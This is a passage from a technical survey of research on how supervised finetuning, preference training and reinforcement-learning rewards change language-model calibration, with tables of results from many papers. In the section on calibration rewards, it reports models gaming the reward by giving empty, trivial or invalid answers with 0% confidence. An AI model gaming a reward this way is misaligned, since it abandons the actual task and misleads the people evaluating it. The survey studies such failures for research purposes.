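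Selecting questions by whether the model already answers them correctly could explain much of the contrast between known and unknown questions, even if the theory is correct. Suppose a model is 80% confident on a large set of questions and gets 80% of them right. If researchers train it only on the questions it gets right, its accuracy on the training set is 100%, and it can lower its loss by raising its confidence to 100%. It is then perfectly calibrated on the selected questions but 20 points overconfident on the full set. Training only on questions it gets wrong has the opposite effect at first, because the model lowers its loss by moving probability away from its most probable answers.

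Milder selection also happens in ordinary finetuning. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), for example, trained a model on another model's step-by-step solutions, keeping only those with the right final answer. This filter probably removed many of the hardest questions.

Selection can't explain overconfidence after training on a complete dataset, as in the standard runs in the CogCalib table. A likelier cause there is repeated passes over a small dataset, which probably also made many image classifiers of the 2010s overconfident. The target for each reference answer is 100%, so a model that has memorised the answers can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more certain. But if it gets 80% of new two-option questions right, a constant confidence of 99% gives an average loss of 0.93 on those questions, compared with 0.50 for a confidence of 80%.

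Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, isolated the effect of repetition by training image classifiers from scratch to tell cars from trucks. When the classifier saw new images in every round of training, its calibration error on test images stayed at or below 0.05. When it saw the same 10,000 images 100 times, it became overconfident. In both cases, its calibration error on the training images fell to about zero. Across many such runs, they found that

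test ECE − training ECE ≤ test error rate − training error rate

in absolute terms. This is an empirical regularity, not a theorem. It implies that a model which fits its training set perfectly can have a calibration error as large as its test error rate. Carrell and colleagues note that endless training would push it to that limit, because a model that is 100% confident in every answer has a calibration error equal to its error rate.

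The finetuned Llama 3 8B came close to this limit. On the small version of WinoGrande, it got 22% of the test questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.205. Across the five datasets in the CogCalib table, the calibration error after standard finetuning was 74% to 96% of the error rate. The model must have assigned probabilities close to 1 to most of its answers, including the wrong ones.

Supervised finetuning can also greatly improve calibration when these conditions are more favourable. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) finetuned the post-trained Qwen3 4B for about one and a half passes over 35,000 examples from seven tasks, then tested it on new questions from the same tasks. Average calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. For three of the tasks, the model's confidence came from a yes-or-no question about its own answer,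 and the training data also contained such questions. But calibration improved just as clearly on the other four tasks, where confidence was the probability of the chosen label.

BoolQ was one of those four, so the results can be roughly compared with Wang and colleagues'. The two finetuned models had similar accuracy on it, 89% and 90%, but the calibration error was 0.013 for Qwen3 and 0.095 for Llama 3. Both groups used the log loss, so the loss alone can't explain the difference. Nor can the difference be attributed to the small number of passes alone, because the models, learning rates and mixtures of tasks also differed. Developers had already trained Qwen3 with reinforcement learning, so the result shows that supervised finetuning can reduce a model's overconfidence, but it doesn't show that finetuning would improve a well-calibrated base model.

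*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), a larger comparison, reports that finetuning worsened calibration in 112 of 216 cases and improved it in 104. The cases combine six models, three tasks and 12 confidence measures. The paper uses "calibration" to mean discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks good outputs above bad ones.

The almost even split may be an artefact. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the changes for average token probability and average token entropy are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign, such as +0.209 and −0.208. High entropy means low confidence, so the changes would look like this if the researchers didn't reverse the entropy scores. By token probability alone, ranking improved in 13 of the 18 combinations, and four of the five exceptions were in maths.

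### Preserving what the model learned in pretraining

Finetuning can also make a model overconfident on text unrelated to the training task. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023) first tested RoBERTa on filling in hidden words, as in its pretraining, and found a calibration error between 0.027 and 0.075 on seven collections of text. The study then finetuned the model to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. After three passes over the training data, the model's average confidence on ordinary Wikipedia text had risen to nearly 100%, although the task makes no sense for such text.

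He and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. They tried several ways to limit it. LoRA freezes the original weights. Weight decay towards the pretrained model penalises every change to its weights, and Mixout randomly resets some weights to their pretrained values during training. The last two methods in the table kept training the model to fill in hidden words while it learned the new task.

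| Training method | Accuracy, questions | ECE, questions | Accuracy, tweets | ECE, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard finetuning | 91.3% | 0.024 | 86.2% | 0.101 |
| LoRA | 88.5% | 0.011 | 85.5% | 0.086 |
| Decay towards pretrained weights | 90.0% | 0.013 | 85.3% | 0.080 |
| Mixout | 89.8% | 0.012 | 83.7% | 0.058 |
| Hidden words in the task's own text | 90.4% | 0.006 | 86.7% | 0.065 |
| Hidden words in Wikipedia text | 90.5% | 0.009 | 86.5% | 0.013 |

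Every method improved calibration on both the familiar question pairs and the unfamiliar tweet pairs. The last method cut calibration error on the tweets by almost 90% without reducing accuracy. It trained the model to match the original RoBERTa's probabilities for hidden words, so it preserved the model's predictions rather than its weights. It also penalised large internal representations, which may have contributed to the improvement.

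Finetuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights, didn't always preserve calibration. On a task that involved choosing the next sentence of a scene, it raised the calibration error on familiar data from 0.014 to 0.051 and lowered accuracy from 84% to 80%.

Forgetting and overlap with pretraining data, which *BaseCal* (2026) lists as separate explanations for overconfidence after finetuning, can both be true. Once a model can answer its training questions, further training on them adds little accuracy but still moves the model away from its pretrained probabilities. If those probabilities were well calibrated, there is good reason to stay close to them, as Kapoor and colleagues' penalty for changing the original predictions also suggests. But He and colleagues started every run from the same RoBERTa model, so their results show the value of preserving a good starting point but don't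 measure how much a better one would help.

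## What preference training and correctness rewards do to base-model calibration

Supervised finetuning uses the same log loss as pretraining, which is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. Preference training and correctness rewards replace log loss with objectives that lack this property, so they can make a model overconfident even if it starts out well calibrated and retains everything it learned in pretraining.

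The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) made the problem widely known. It compared the calibration of the base and post-trained models on part of MMLU, using the probabilities they gave to the four answer letters. Calibration error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in OpenAI's exam tests, so post-training had changed GPT-4's confidence without making it less knowledgeable. Both calibration errors cover all four options, which makes them look smaller than errors for the chosen option alone would. OpenAI disclosed that it had used RLHF but almost nothing else about the training, so the comparison can't show which part of it worsened calibration.

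### How a reward concentrates probability

Suppose a base model gives answer A 70% and answer B 30% on a large group of questions, and A is right on 70% of them. The model is calibrated, but it can't tell which questions are the exceptions. Developers then train it with a correctness reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers A with probability p, its average reward is

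0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

The expected reward is 0.58 when p, the model's probability of answering A, is at the calibrated value of 70%, and 0.70 when the model always answers A. The reward therefore pushes p towards 100%, whereas the log loss on the same questions is lowest at 70%.

Always answering A makes sense for a user who wants one answer, but the answer's probability no longer reflects the model's uncertainty. An answer that started at 90% and one that started at 60% could both end up near 100%, and the output would not show which is more likely to be correct.

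Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, give the distribution that maximises the reward minus this penalty:

p(answer) ∝ p₀(answer) × e^(R(answer)/β)

Here p₀ is the starting model's probability, R is the average reward for the answer and β is the strength of the penalty. In the example, R is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The probability of A rises from 70% to about 86% if β is 0.4, and to about 99% if β is 0.1. A stronger penalty keeps the model closer to 70%, but no finite penalty keeps it exactly there.

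Preference training has a similar effect. The usual reward model is fitted so that the difference R(A) − R(B) equals the log-odds that graders prefer A. If 70% of graders prefer A, the difference is ln(7/3), and the formula gives odds of

(7/3)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, that is a probability of 84%. The trained model now favours A more strongly than the graders do, although the base model matched them exactly. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this preference collapse. They describe it with an inequality, in which π is the trained model's probability:

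π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)) > share of people who prefer A

Preference data can make the collapse worse. A dataset often contains only one judgment of each pair of answers, so it records one answer as better even if some people would have disagreed. DPO can then keep lowering its loss by raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's.

In this idealised example, a temperature of 1 + 1/β would restore the original 70% exactly. This may help explain why a single temperature largely corrected the calibration of the preference-trained models that Kadavath and colleagues tested. Real graders also respond to tone, length and style, so the distortion may differ between questions.

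### Two early studies that found little harm

Not every experiment with RLHF has found overconfidence. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) followed the base model LLaMA 7B through supervised finetuning and then RLHF. They measured calibration on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and answering MMLU questions. Supervised finetuning generally made calibration worse, but RLHF added no significant harm, even after three passes over the data.

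Zhu and colleagues may have missed an effect of RLHF because of how they set up the experiment. They applied RLHF to a model that supervised finetuning had already made less calibrated, so the result doesn't show what RLHF would do to a well-calibrated base model. They also used LoRA for the reinforcement learning, and in their supervised runs, extra passes with LoRA often changed the calibration error by only about 0.001, while full finetuning visibly increased it. The preference data were GPT-4's rankings of other models' replies, not human rankings.

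Mukobi and colleagues also started from LLaMA 7B and compared RLHF with their own method, SuperHF. SuperHF samples a batch of replies (16, for example), picks the best one using a reward model, and finetunes on it with the log loss. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting probabilities. The table shows the calibration error on MMLU, measured here as the mean squared distance between the calibration curve and perfect calibration.

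| Starting model | Before | After RLHF | After SuperHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, base | 0.0212 | 0.0162 | 0.0158 |
| LLaMA 7B, supervised finetuning | 0.0081 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 |

The square roots are easier to interpret. For the base model, RLHF reduced the typical gap from about 15 percentage points to 13. For the finetuned model, RLHF increased it from 9 points to 10, and SuperHF reduced it to 7.

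The improvement from RLHF in the top row is weak evidence that preference training is harmless to calibration, because RLHF barely raised the reward in that run. When RLHF started from the finetuned model, it clearly raised the reward and slightly worsened calibration. SuperHF raised the reward in both cases and still improved calibration. Mukobi and colleagues suggest that SuperHF's log loss may be the reason. But that loss applies to replies selected by a reward model, so it doesn't directly reward accurate probabilities about which answer is correct. The penalty for moving away from the starting distribution may matter as much.

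The starting model and the exam can't explain all of the disagreement, since both groups used LLaMA 7B and MMLU. The groups even disagree about supervised finetuning, which more than halved the calibration error in the SuperHF experiments. Training length may explain part of this. Zhu and colleagues also saw better calibration on MMLU after one pass through the training data in some of their runs, but the gain disappeared with further passes when they trained all the weights.

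The two papers also measure calibration differently. Zhu and colleagues used the model's chosen answer and weighted each confidence group by its size. Mukobi and colleagues used the probabilities of all four options and compared the calibration curve with the diagonal, so a group with very few answers may have counted as much as a large one.

### Newer models, stage by stage

Released checkpoints now make it easier to separate the effects of each training stage. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the Allen Institute for AI's versions of Llama 3.1 8B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. *BaseCal* reports the same stages for OLMo-2 7B on TriviaQA, where the models answered in free text. The table shows the calibration error after each stage, with each stage starting from the model in the row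 above.

| Latest training stage | Llama 3.1 8B, letter probabilities | OLMo-2 7B, token probabilities | OLMo-2 7B, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning | 0.149 | 0.163 | 0.300 |
| DPO | 0.251 | 0.196 | 0.227 |
| Correctness reward | 0.252 | 0.212 | 0.205 |

The calibration error of answer probabilities rose after DPO in both families, and it rose much more for Llama. This agrees with the Mistral comparison, in which calibration broke down after DPO. But DPO can't be the only cause, because both models already had sizeable calibration errors after supervised finetuning. The OLMo-2 base model was better calibrated than any of its post-trained versions.

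The correctness reward added only 0.001 for Llama and 0.016 for OLMo-2. These small increases don't show that such rewards are harmless, because the rewards came last, after DPO had already concentrated the probabilities, and they apply to problems that a program can check, while these tests cover medicine and trivia. Neither experiment shows what a long course of correctness rewards would do if applied directly to a base model.

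OLMo-2's stated confidence improved over the same stages in which its token probabilities got worse, so whether DPO seems to help or hurt calibration depends on which of the two a researcher measures. *BaseCal* links the quality of stated confidence to a model's ability to follow instructions, which post-training is meant to improve. Cruz and colleagues saw a similar split between letter probabilities and written numbers in their census study.

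The choice of models matters too. Xiao and colleagues measured calibration errors of 0.142 to 0.201 in four post-trained models on a mixture of three multiple-choice exams. They had deliberately chosen models with poor calibration. Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1 8B was reasonably well calibrated in their tests, so they used a DPO-trained version of Llama from another developer. Their results show that severe overconfidence is common enough to find in several families, but not how common it is. (They also describe one of the four, Vicuna 7B, as an RLHF model, although its developers report only supervised finetuning.)

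Xiao and colleagues then finetuned the four models on 3,000 exam questions with known answers, using the log loss:

| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature | ECE, finetuning | Accuracy before | Accuracy, finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62% | 64% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43% | 45% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62% | 66% |
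| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63% | 65% |

Finetuning did better than temperature scaling in every case, and it also lowered the error on science questions from a dataset outside the training mixture. The quality of the models' chat replies hardly changed. For example, GPT-4 preferred the Llama model's replies to standard reference replies 21.4% of the time before this finetuning and 22.6% after it. A model can therefore stop being overconfident on exams and still keep most of what it learned from preference training.

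These results don't establish that preference collapse caused the overconfidence. The graders in preference training compare whole replies to requests, not the answer letters A to D in exam questions. Xiao and colleagues argue that the tendency to favour one reply carries over to exam questions. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the amount of collapse to see whether exam calibration changed with it.

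### When ranking suffers as well

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, found that the post-trained Llama 2 7B Chat was also worse than its base model at discrimination. A rule that inflated every confidence in the same way would not have caused this. They drew 12 answers to each question and measured uncertainty by the spread in the answers' meanings. In one condition, all 12 answers came from a single phrasing of the question, and in another, two came from each of six paraphrases. The table shows the AUROC on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

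| Model | TriviaQA, one phrasing | TriviaQA, six phrasings | Natural Questions, one phrasing | Natural Questions, six phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 0.792 | 0.836 | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Cox and colleagues use AUROC to measure what they call "calibration", but it measures only ranking. Paraphrasing closed about half the gap for the chat model but hardly helped the base model. The chat model's answers also depended more on the wording. With two phrasings, differences between phrasings accounted for 38% of the variation in its trivia answers, compared with 34% for the base model. If wording had made no difference, the figure would have been about 17%.

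A chat model that gives the same answer 12 times to one phrasing of a question may answer differently when the wording changes, which reveals uncertainty that repeated sampling missed. This fits the two-answer example, where 12 samples will usually all be A once A has 99%, whether the model started at 60% or 90%. Llama 2 Chat might still have given slightly lower probabilities to answers that started out less certain, but 12 samples would be too few to show the difference. The experiment therefore shows that the answers users would see carry less information about correctness, but not that the model has lost that information.

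### Using the base model as a reference

A well-calibrated base model might help correct the calibration of a model post-trained from it. Luo and colleagues do this without an answer key. Their method, DACA, gives both models the same multiple-choice questions and looks for the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

The method fits its temperature only on questions where the base and post-trained models choose the same option. Suppose the base model gives A 70% and B 30%, while the post-trained model gives B 95%. No temperature can put A ahead of B, so the closest match is an even split, which needs an infinitely high temperature. A few such questions would push the temperature shared by all questions much too high. The base model's 70% also describes how often A is right, which is little help in estimating how often the post-trained model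 is right when it picks B.

On MMLU, DACA reduced the average calibration error of the post-trained Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086. Fitting a temperature to small sets of graded questions reduced the error to 0.097.

*BaseCal* extends the idea to free-text answers. It feeds the question and the post-trained model's reply to the base model, then uses the average probability that the base model assigns to the reply's tokens as the confidence. The user still gets the post-trained model's answer, but has to run a second model to get the confidence.

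A cheaper version avoids running the base model on each new question. Just before the output layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called its final hidden state. The researchers recorded this state in both models for the same questions and replies, and fitted a linear map:

predicted base state = W × (post-trained state) + b

The map's matrix W and vector b are chosen to minimise the squared difference between its output and the true base states, using up to 10,000 questions without their correct answers. For a new question, the map is applied to the post-trained model's state, and the base model's output layer turns the result into probabilities for the tokens of the reply. The table shows the calibration errors of three post-trained models.

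| Post-trained model | Test | Own probabilities | Base model scores the reply | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.139 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Natural Questions | 0.556 | 0.316 | 0.338 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 0.257 | 0.039 | 0.089 |
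| OLMo-2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| OLMo-2 7B | Natural Questions | 0.440 | 0.230 | 0.271 |
| OLMo-2 7B | MMLU | 0.247 | 0.047 | 0.053 |

Across these tests and two more sets of free-text questions, scoring the reply with the base model cut the average error by 56%, and the linear map cut it by 50%. Scoring with the base model also worked for larger models. For Qwen2.5 72B on TriviaQA, it reduced the error from 0.209 to 0.044. On MMLU, both versions beat DACA for Llama and OLMo-2, but only scoring with the base model beat it for Qwen2.5.

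The results on Natural Questions are much weaker. For Llama, the error fell from 0.453 to 0.246, so confidence and accuracy still differed by about 25 percentage points. Fitting a temperature to graded answers reduced the error to 0.046, which shows that most of the remaining error was avoidable.

One likely reason is that an average token probability isn't the probability that an answer is right. If the base model assigns a probability of 30% to a person's first name and 98% to the surname that follows it, the average is 64%, but the probability of the full name is 29%. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory doesn't predict that such averages will be calibrated, and it doesn't cover answers that another model chose.

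When the researchers fitted the temperature on one set of free-text questions and used it on another, the calibration error was on average 0.089 higher than on the original set. The linear map did about as well on new sets as on the sets it was trained on, so it learned something more general than one model's accuracy on one dataset.

### Whether post-training erases the signal or hides it

*BaseCal* concludes from the linear map that post-training does not entirely destroy calibration information, but whether that is right depends on where one looks for it.

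Some of the signal remains in the output after DPO and the correctness reward. Before correction, the Brier scores of Luo and colleagues' three Llama checkpoints were 0.237 after supervised finetuning, 0.282 after DPO and 0.282 after the correctness reward. After DACA they were 0.213, 0.212 and 0.212. DACA's single temperature adds no information about individual questions, so on this test the letter probabilities after DPO and the correctness reward must already have been about as informative as those after supervised finetuning, but overconfident. The comparison doesn't include the base model, so it can't show whether supervised finetuning had already removed some of the signal.

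A model's hidden states may also contain information that its output doesn't show. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) added a small network that reads a post-trained model's hidden states and predicts a separate temperature for each token, without using a base model. They trained the network on general instructions and replies, then tested it on other tasks. For Llama 2 7B Chat, calibration error fell from 0.298 to 0.125 on MMLU and from 0.221 to 0.069 on TriviaQA. A single temperature for all tokens, fitted to the same data, reduced the errors only to 0.270 and 0.187.

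The hidden states therefore helped show where confidence was too high, but the corrected confidences were not very informative. The chat model answered 47.4% of the MMLU questions correctly, so a constant confidence of 47.4% would have had a Brier score of 0.249. The corrected confidences did better, at 0.227, but on TruthfulQA they scored 0.264, worse than the 0.218 a constant would have scored. The small network also learned from reference replies, so it may have learned new rules about which contexts are difficult instead of uncovering a signal from pretraining.

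The two versions of *BaseCal* support different conclusions. In one, the base model scores the reply, so the method would work equally well even if post-training had removed all information about uncertainty from the other model. The other version uses a linear map whose only input is the post-trained model's hidden state. This is better evidence that the information survives post-training, because the map could not have worked, especially on new sets of questions, if the hidden state contained nothing related to the base model's confidence. A more flexible three-layer network reduced the average error only from 0.138 to 0.123, so the linear map already captured most of the recoverable information.

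However, the map was trained to reproduce the base model's states, which were then passed through the base model's output layer. The result shows that an outside tool can extract the information, but it doesn't show that the post-trained model still uses it when choosing an answer or stating a confidence. Using probes, Miao and Ungar found the same gap between the information that can be extracted and the information the model uses in a base model.

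The extracted information may also be more about the question than the model. Luo and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's calibration error on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070 using the base version of Gemma 3 12B, a model from another company. Base models from the Qwen and Llama families worked nearly as well, with errors of 0.078 and 0.080. These models' outputs could only reflect how hard the questions were for language models in general, which was enough to find a good temperature. The models could not have preserved a signal that GPT-4o lost in post-training.

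Researchers could help separate these explanations by fitting the same kind of linear map from an unrelated model's states to the base model's. If this map restored calibration equally well, the original result would mostly reflect the difficulty of the questions. If the map from the post-trained model's states worked clearly better, that would be evidence that some of the uncertainty specific to the base model remained after post-training. Testing whether the post-trained model still uses that information would also require changing the relevant part of its hidden state and checking whether its answers or stated confidence changed.

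## Why starting confidence matters when calibration is rewarded

A correctness reward doesn't depend on how sure the model was. Developers can change this by having the model state its confidence with each answer and rewarding accurate confidence. This can work very well, but the result may depend on which confidence values the model tends to state when training begins.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

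Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = y − (q − y)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single answer. With 90% confidence, a right answer gets a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence gets −0.01.

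Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. Its expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the average reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the average reward is highest when the model states the true chance that the answer is right (q = p). The average reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, but only about 0.24 if it states 95%. An answer with a 30% chance earns at most 0.09 on average.

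The training algorithm doesn't need to know p. It samples several replies to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

Damani and colleagues started their main experiments from Qwen2.5 7B, a true base model. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table shows results on HotpotQA and averages over six unfamiliar question sets.

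| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

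This table measures stated confidence, so the base model's high calibration error is consistent with the good results for base models' answer probabilities. After training with the correctness reward alone, the model stated a confidence between 90% and 100% for nearly every answer, and these confidences were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. With RLCR, the model's stated confidences covered the whole range, and it lost almost no accuracy on HotpotQA. Calibration was still poor on the unfamiliar datasets, with an average error of 0.21.

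Rewarding calibration alone is much riskier. When Damani and colleagues used only the Brier term, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but reduced its accuracy to zero.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

A correctness reward doesn't always prevent this. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, a model that honestly states p earns on average

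p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, the expected reward is about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, which is better whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so no fixed bonus for correctness can always outweigh it. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus does work with any proper scoring rule whose penalties are bounded in the relevant sense, such as the Brier score.

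The same problem appeared in a small guessing game, where the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. With the logarithmic reward, the model almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier reward, it was right 34% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02.

On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version didn't collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5% and its calibration error was 0.07, only slightly worse than RLCR. So a reward can favour deliberately wrong answers without training the model to give them.

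Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found such failures on ordinary datasets. One of their rewards doubled the Brier penalty, so a model that reports its true chance p of being correct earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. They used this reward to train Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, a post-trained model, on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. Accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under a correctness reward and 63% and 20% under the ordinary Brier penalty. One would expect this pattern if the model gave up mainly on questions it was likely to get wrong.

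The damage varied a lot between datasets. On a set of difficult maths problems, both the doubled penalty and the logarithmic reward reduced accuracy to almost zero, but on an easier maths set the doubled penalty did almost no harm.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that are highest on average when a model reports its confidence honestly, but that punish overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. The models' errors mostly shifted toward the kind that was punished less. In theory all these rewards have the same optimum, so the shift shows that training stops before reaching it, and that the path training takes affects the model's final calibration.

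### Why rarely stated values are hard to learn

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* uses the term "confidence prior" for the distribution of these values before reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled ten replies per maths question from three models, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. For each model, fewer than 5% of replies stated a confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers usually came with one of a few high values.

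The study's "base" models are off-the-shelf models that developers had already post-trained to reason and follow instructions. Its results therefore describe how post-trained models state confidence, not what pretraining alone produces.

To see why a narrow prior slows learning, suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model can state either 95% or 60%. The choice affects only the Brier part of the reward, which averages −0.3625 for stating 95% and −0.24 for stating 60%. In exact gradient training, the score that the softmax function turns into the probability of value i changes in proportion to

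πᵢ × (uᵢ − average reward)

where πᵢ is the probability that the model states value i, and uᵢ is the average reward for stating it. If the model states 60% only 2% of the time, the average reward is about −0.360, and the update towards 60% is

0.02 × (−0.24 + 0.360) ≈ 0.0024

If it states 60% half the time, the average reward is −0.30125 and the update is

0.5 × (−0.24 + 0.30125) ≈ 0.031

The second update is about 13 times as large, although the advantage of stating 60% over 95% is the same in both cases. Sampling can also leave the model with nothing to learn from directly. If it draws eight replies, each with a 2% chance of stating 60%, there is an 85% chance that none of them does, and the group then contains no direct evidence that 60% would earn more.

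The study proves a general version of this result. If the model states one value with probability 1 − ε, the sizes of all the updates add up to at most 2ε. This explains why learning is slow within a limited training budget. A long enough run with exact gradients would still reach the better value, because the updates are small but not zero.

Another result gives the cost of remaining concentrated:

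expected Brier score ≥ p(1 − p) + δ² × (1 − m)

Here m is the probability that the stated confidence is within δ of the true chance p. In the example, stating 95% in 98% of replies gives an expected Brier score of 0.36, compared with 0.24 for always stating 60%. The bound applies to whatever distribution the model has at the time, so it doesn't by itself show that a narrow prior will persist through training.

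The evidence that it does survive comes from experiments in which researchers trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR and two other rewards, drawing eight replies per question. The eight replies contained fewer than 5.3 different confidence values on average. During training, calibration error fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. Training had corrected the models' overall level of confidence without teaching them which answers deserved less confidence.

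The finished RLCR model looks better on benchmarks, with an AUROC on maths of 0.82, up from 0.72 before training. The training runs discarded questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, which may have made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart during training. But even on benchmarks, the model's confidence responded weakly to difficulty. Its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath, a set of science and maths problems, than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

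### Spreading confidence before reinforcement learning

The proposed remedy is CalibSFT, a stage of supervised finetuning that widens the range of stated confidences before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers sampled 50 replies to each training question and replaced the confidence in each reply with

target = ½ × (share of the 50 replies that were right) + ½ × (1 if this reply was right, 0 if not)

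If 60% of the replies to a question are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The average target is then 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. The study proves that the average target always equals the success rate, so under a proper scoring rule the best single confidence for the question is still its true success rate.

The finetuning uses the log loss on the confidence tokens, so the model learns the whole distribution of targets, not just their average. A model that can't tell its right replies from its wrong ones would therefore learn to state 80% confidence in 60% of cases and 30% confidence in the rest. This isn't ideal final behaviour, but it gives reinforcement learning a range of values to compare.

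Many questions were so easy or so hard that the replies were all right or all wrong, and 61% of the targets were exactly 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore kept 349 examples for each of 100 target values. The model learned confidence from all of these replies but reasoning and answers only from the right ones, so it wouldn't imitate mistakes.

The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B, averaged over eight maths benchmarks and eight benchmarks of other kinds, mostly factual questions.

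| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (post-trained model) | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Correctness reward | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Adding CalibSFT before RLCR lowered calibration error by about 40% on both groups of tasks and raised accuracy by almost two points on each. Three repeat runs with different random seeds gave similar results. On tasks other than maths, CalibSFT alone greatly reduced overconfidence, but its AUROC was lower than the original model's. Supervised training had taught the model to state lower confidence without helping it tell its right answers from its wrong ones on unfamiliar questions.

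The gain would matter to someone who accepts answers only above a confidence threshold. With the threshold set to guarantee at most 10% error on maths, the RLCR model could answer 31% of the questions and the model with both stages 63%.

The model also learns about its own accuracy from the CalibSFT labels, so it is harder to say how much of the gain comes from spreading the confidence values. The researchers compared balanced targets with unbalanced ones. Balancing raised the effective number of confidence values in use from 3 to 30 but slightly lowered AUROC, from 0.817 to 0.799. They measured this before reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't test the central claim that a wider spread helps afterwards. A cleaner test would be to run RLCR from both versions of the model.

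CalibSFT also adds a lot of computation. Sampling the 50 replies per question took about 147 GPU-hours, more than the 127 needed for 200 steps of RLCR. Developers can reuse those replies for several training runs, and sampling ten replies per question instead would take about 32 GPU-hours. But a fair test of the starting point would give the ordinary RLCR run a similar amount of extra training.

### Whether a better reward can replace a better start

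*On the Pitfalls* tested five ways of rewarding confidence, each with and without CalibSFT. ReDoubt, for example, first trains for correctness and then uses a logarithmic score with a capped penalty, and C3RL has the model state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 9. The table shows the calibration errors.

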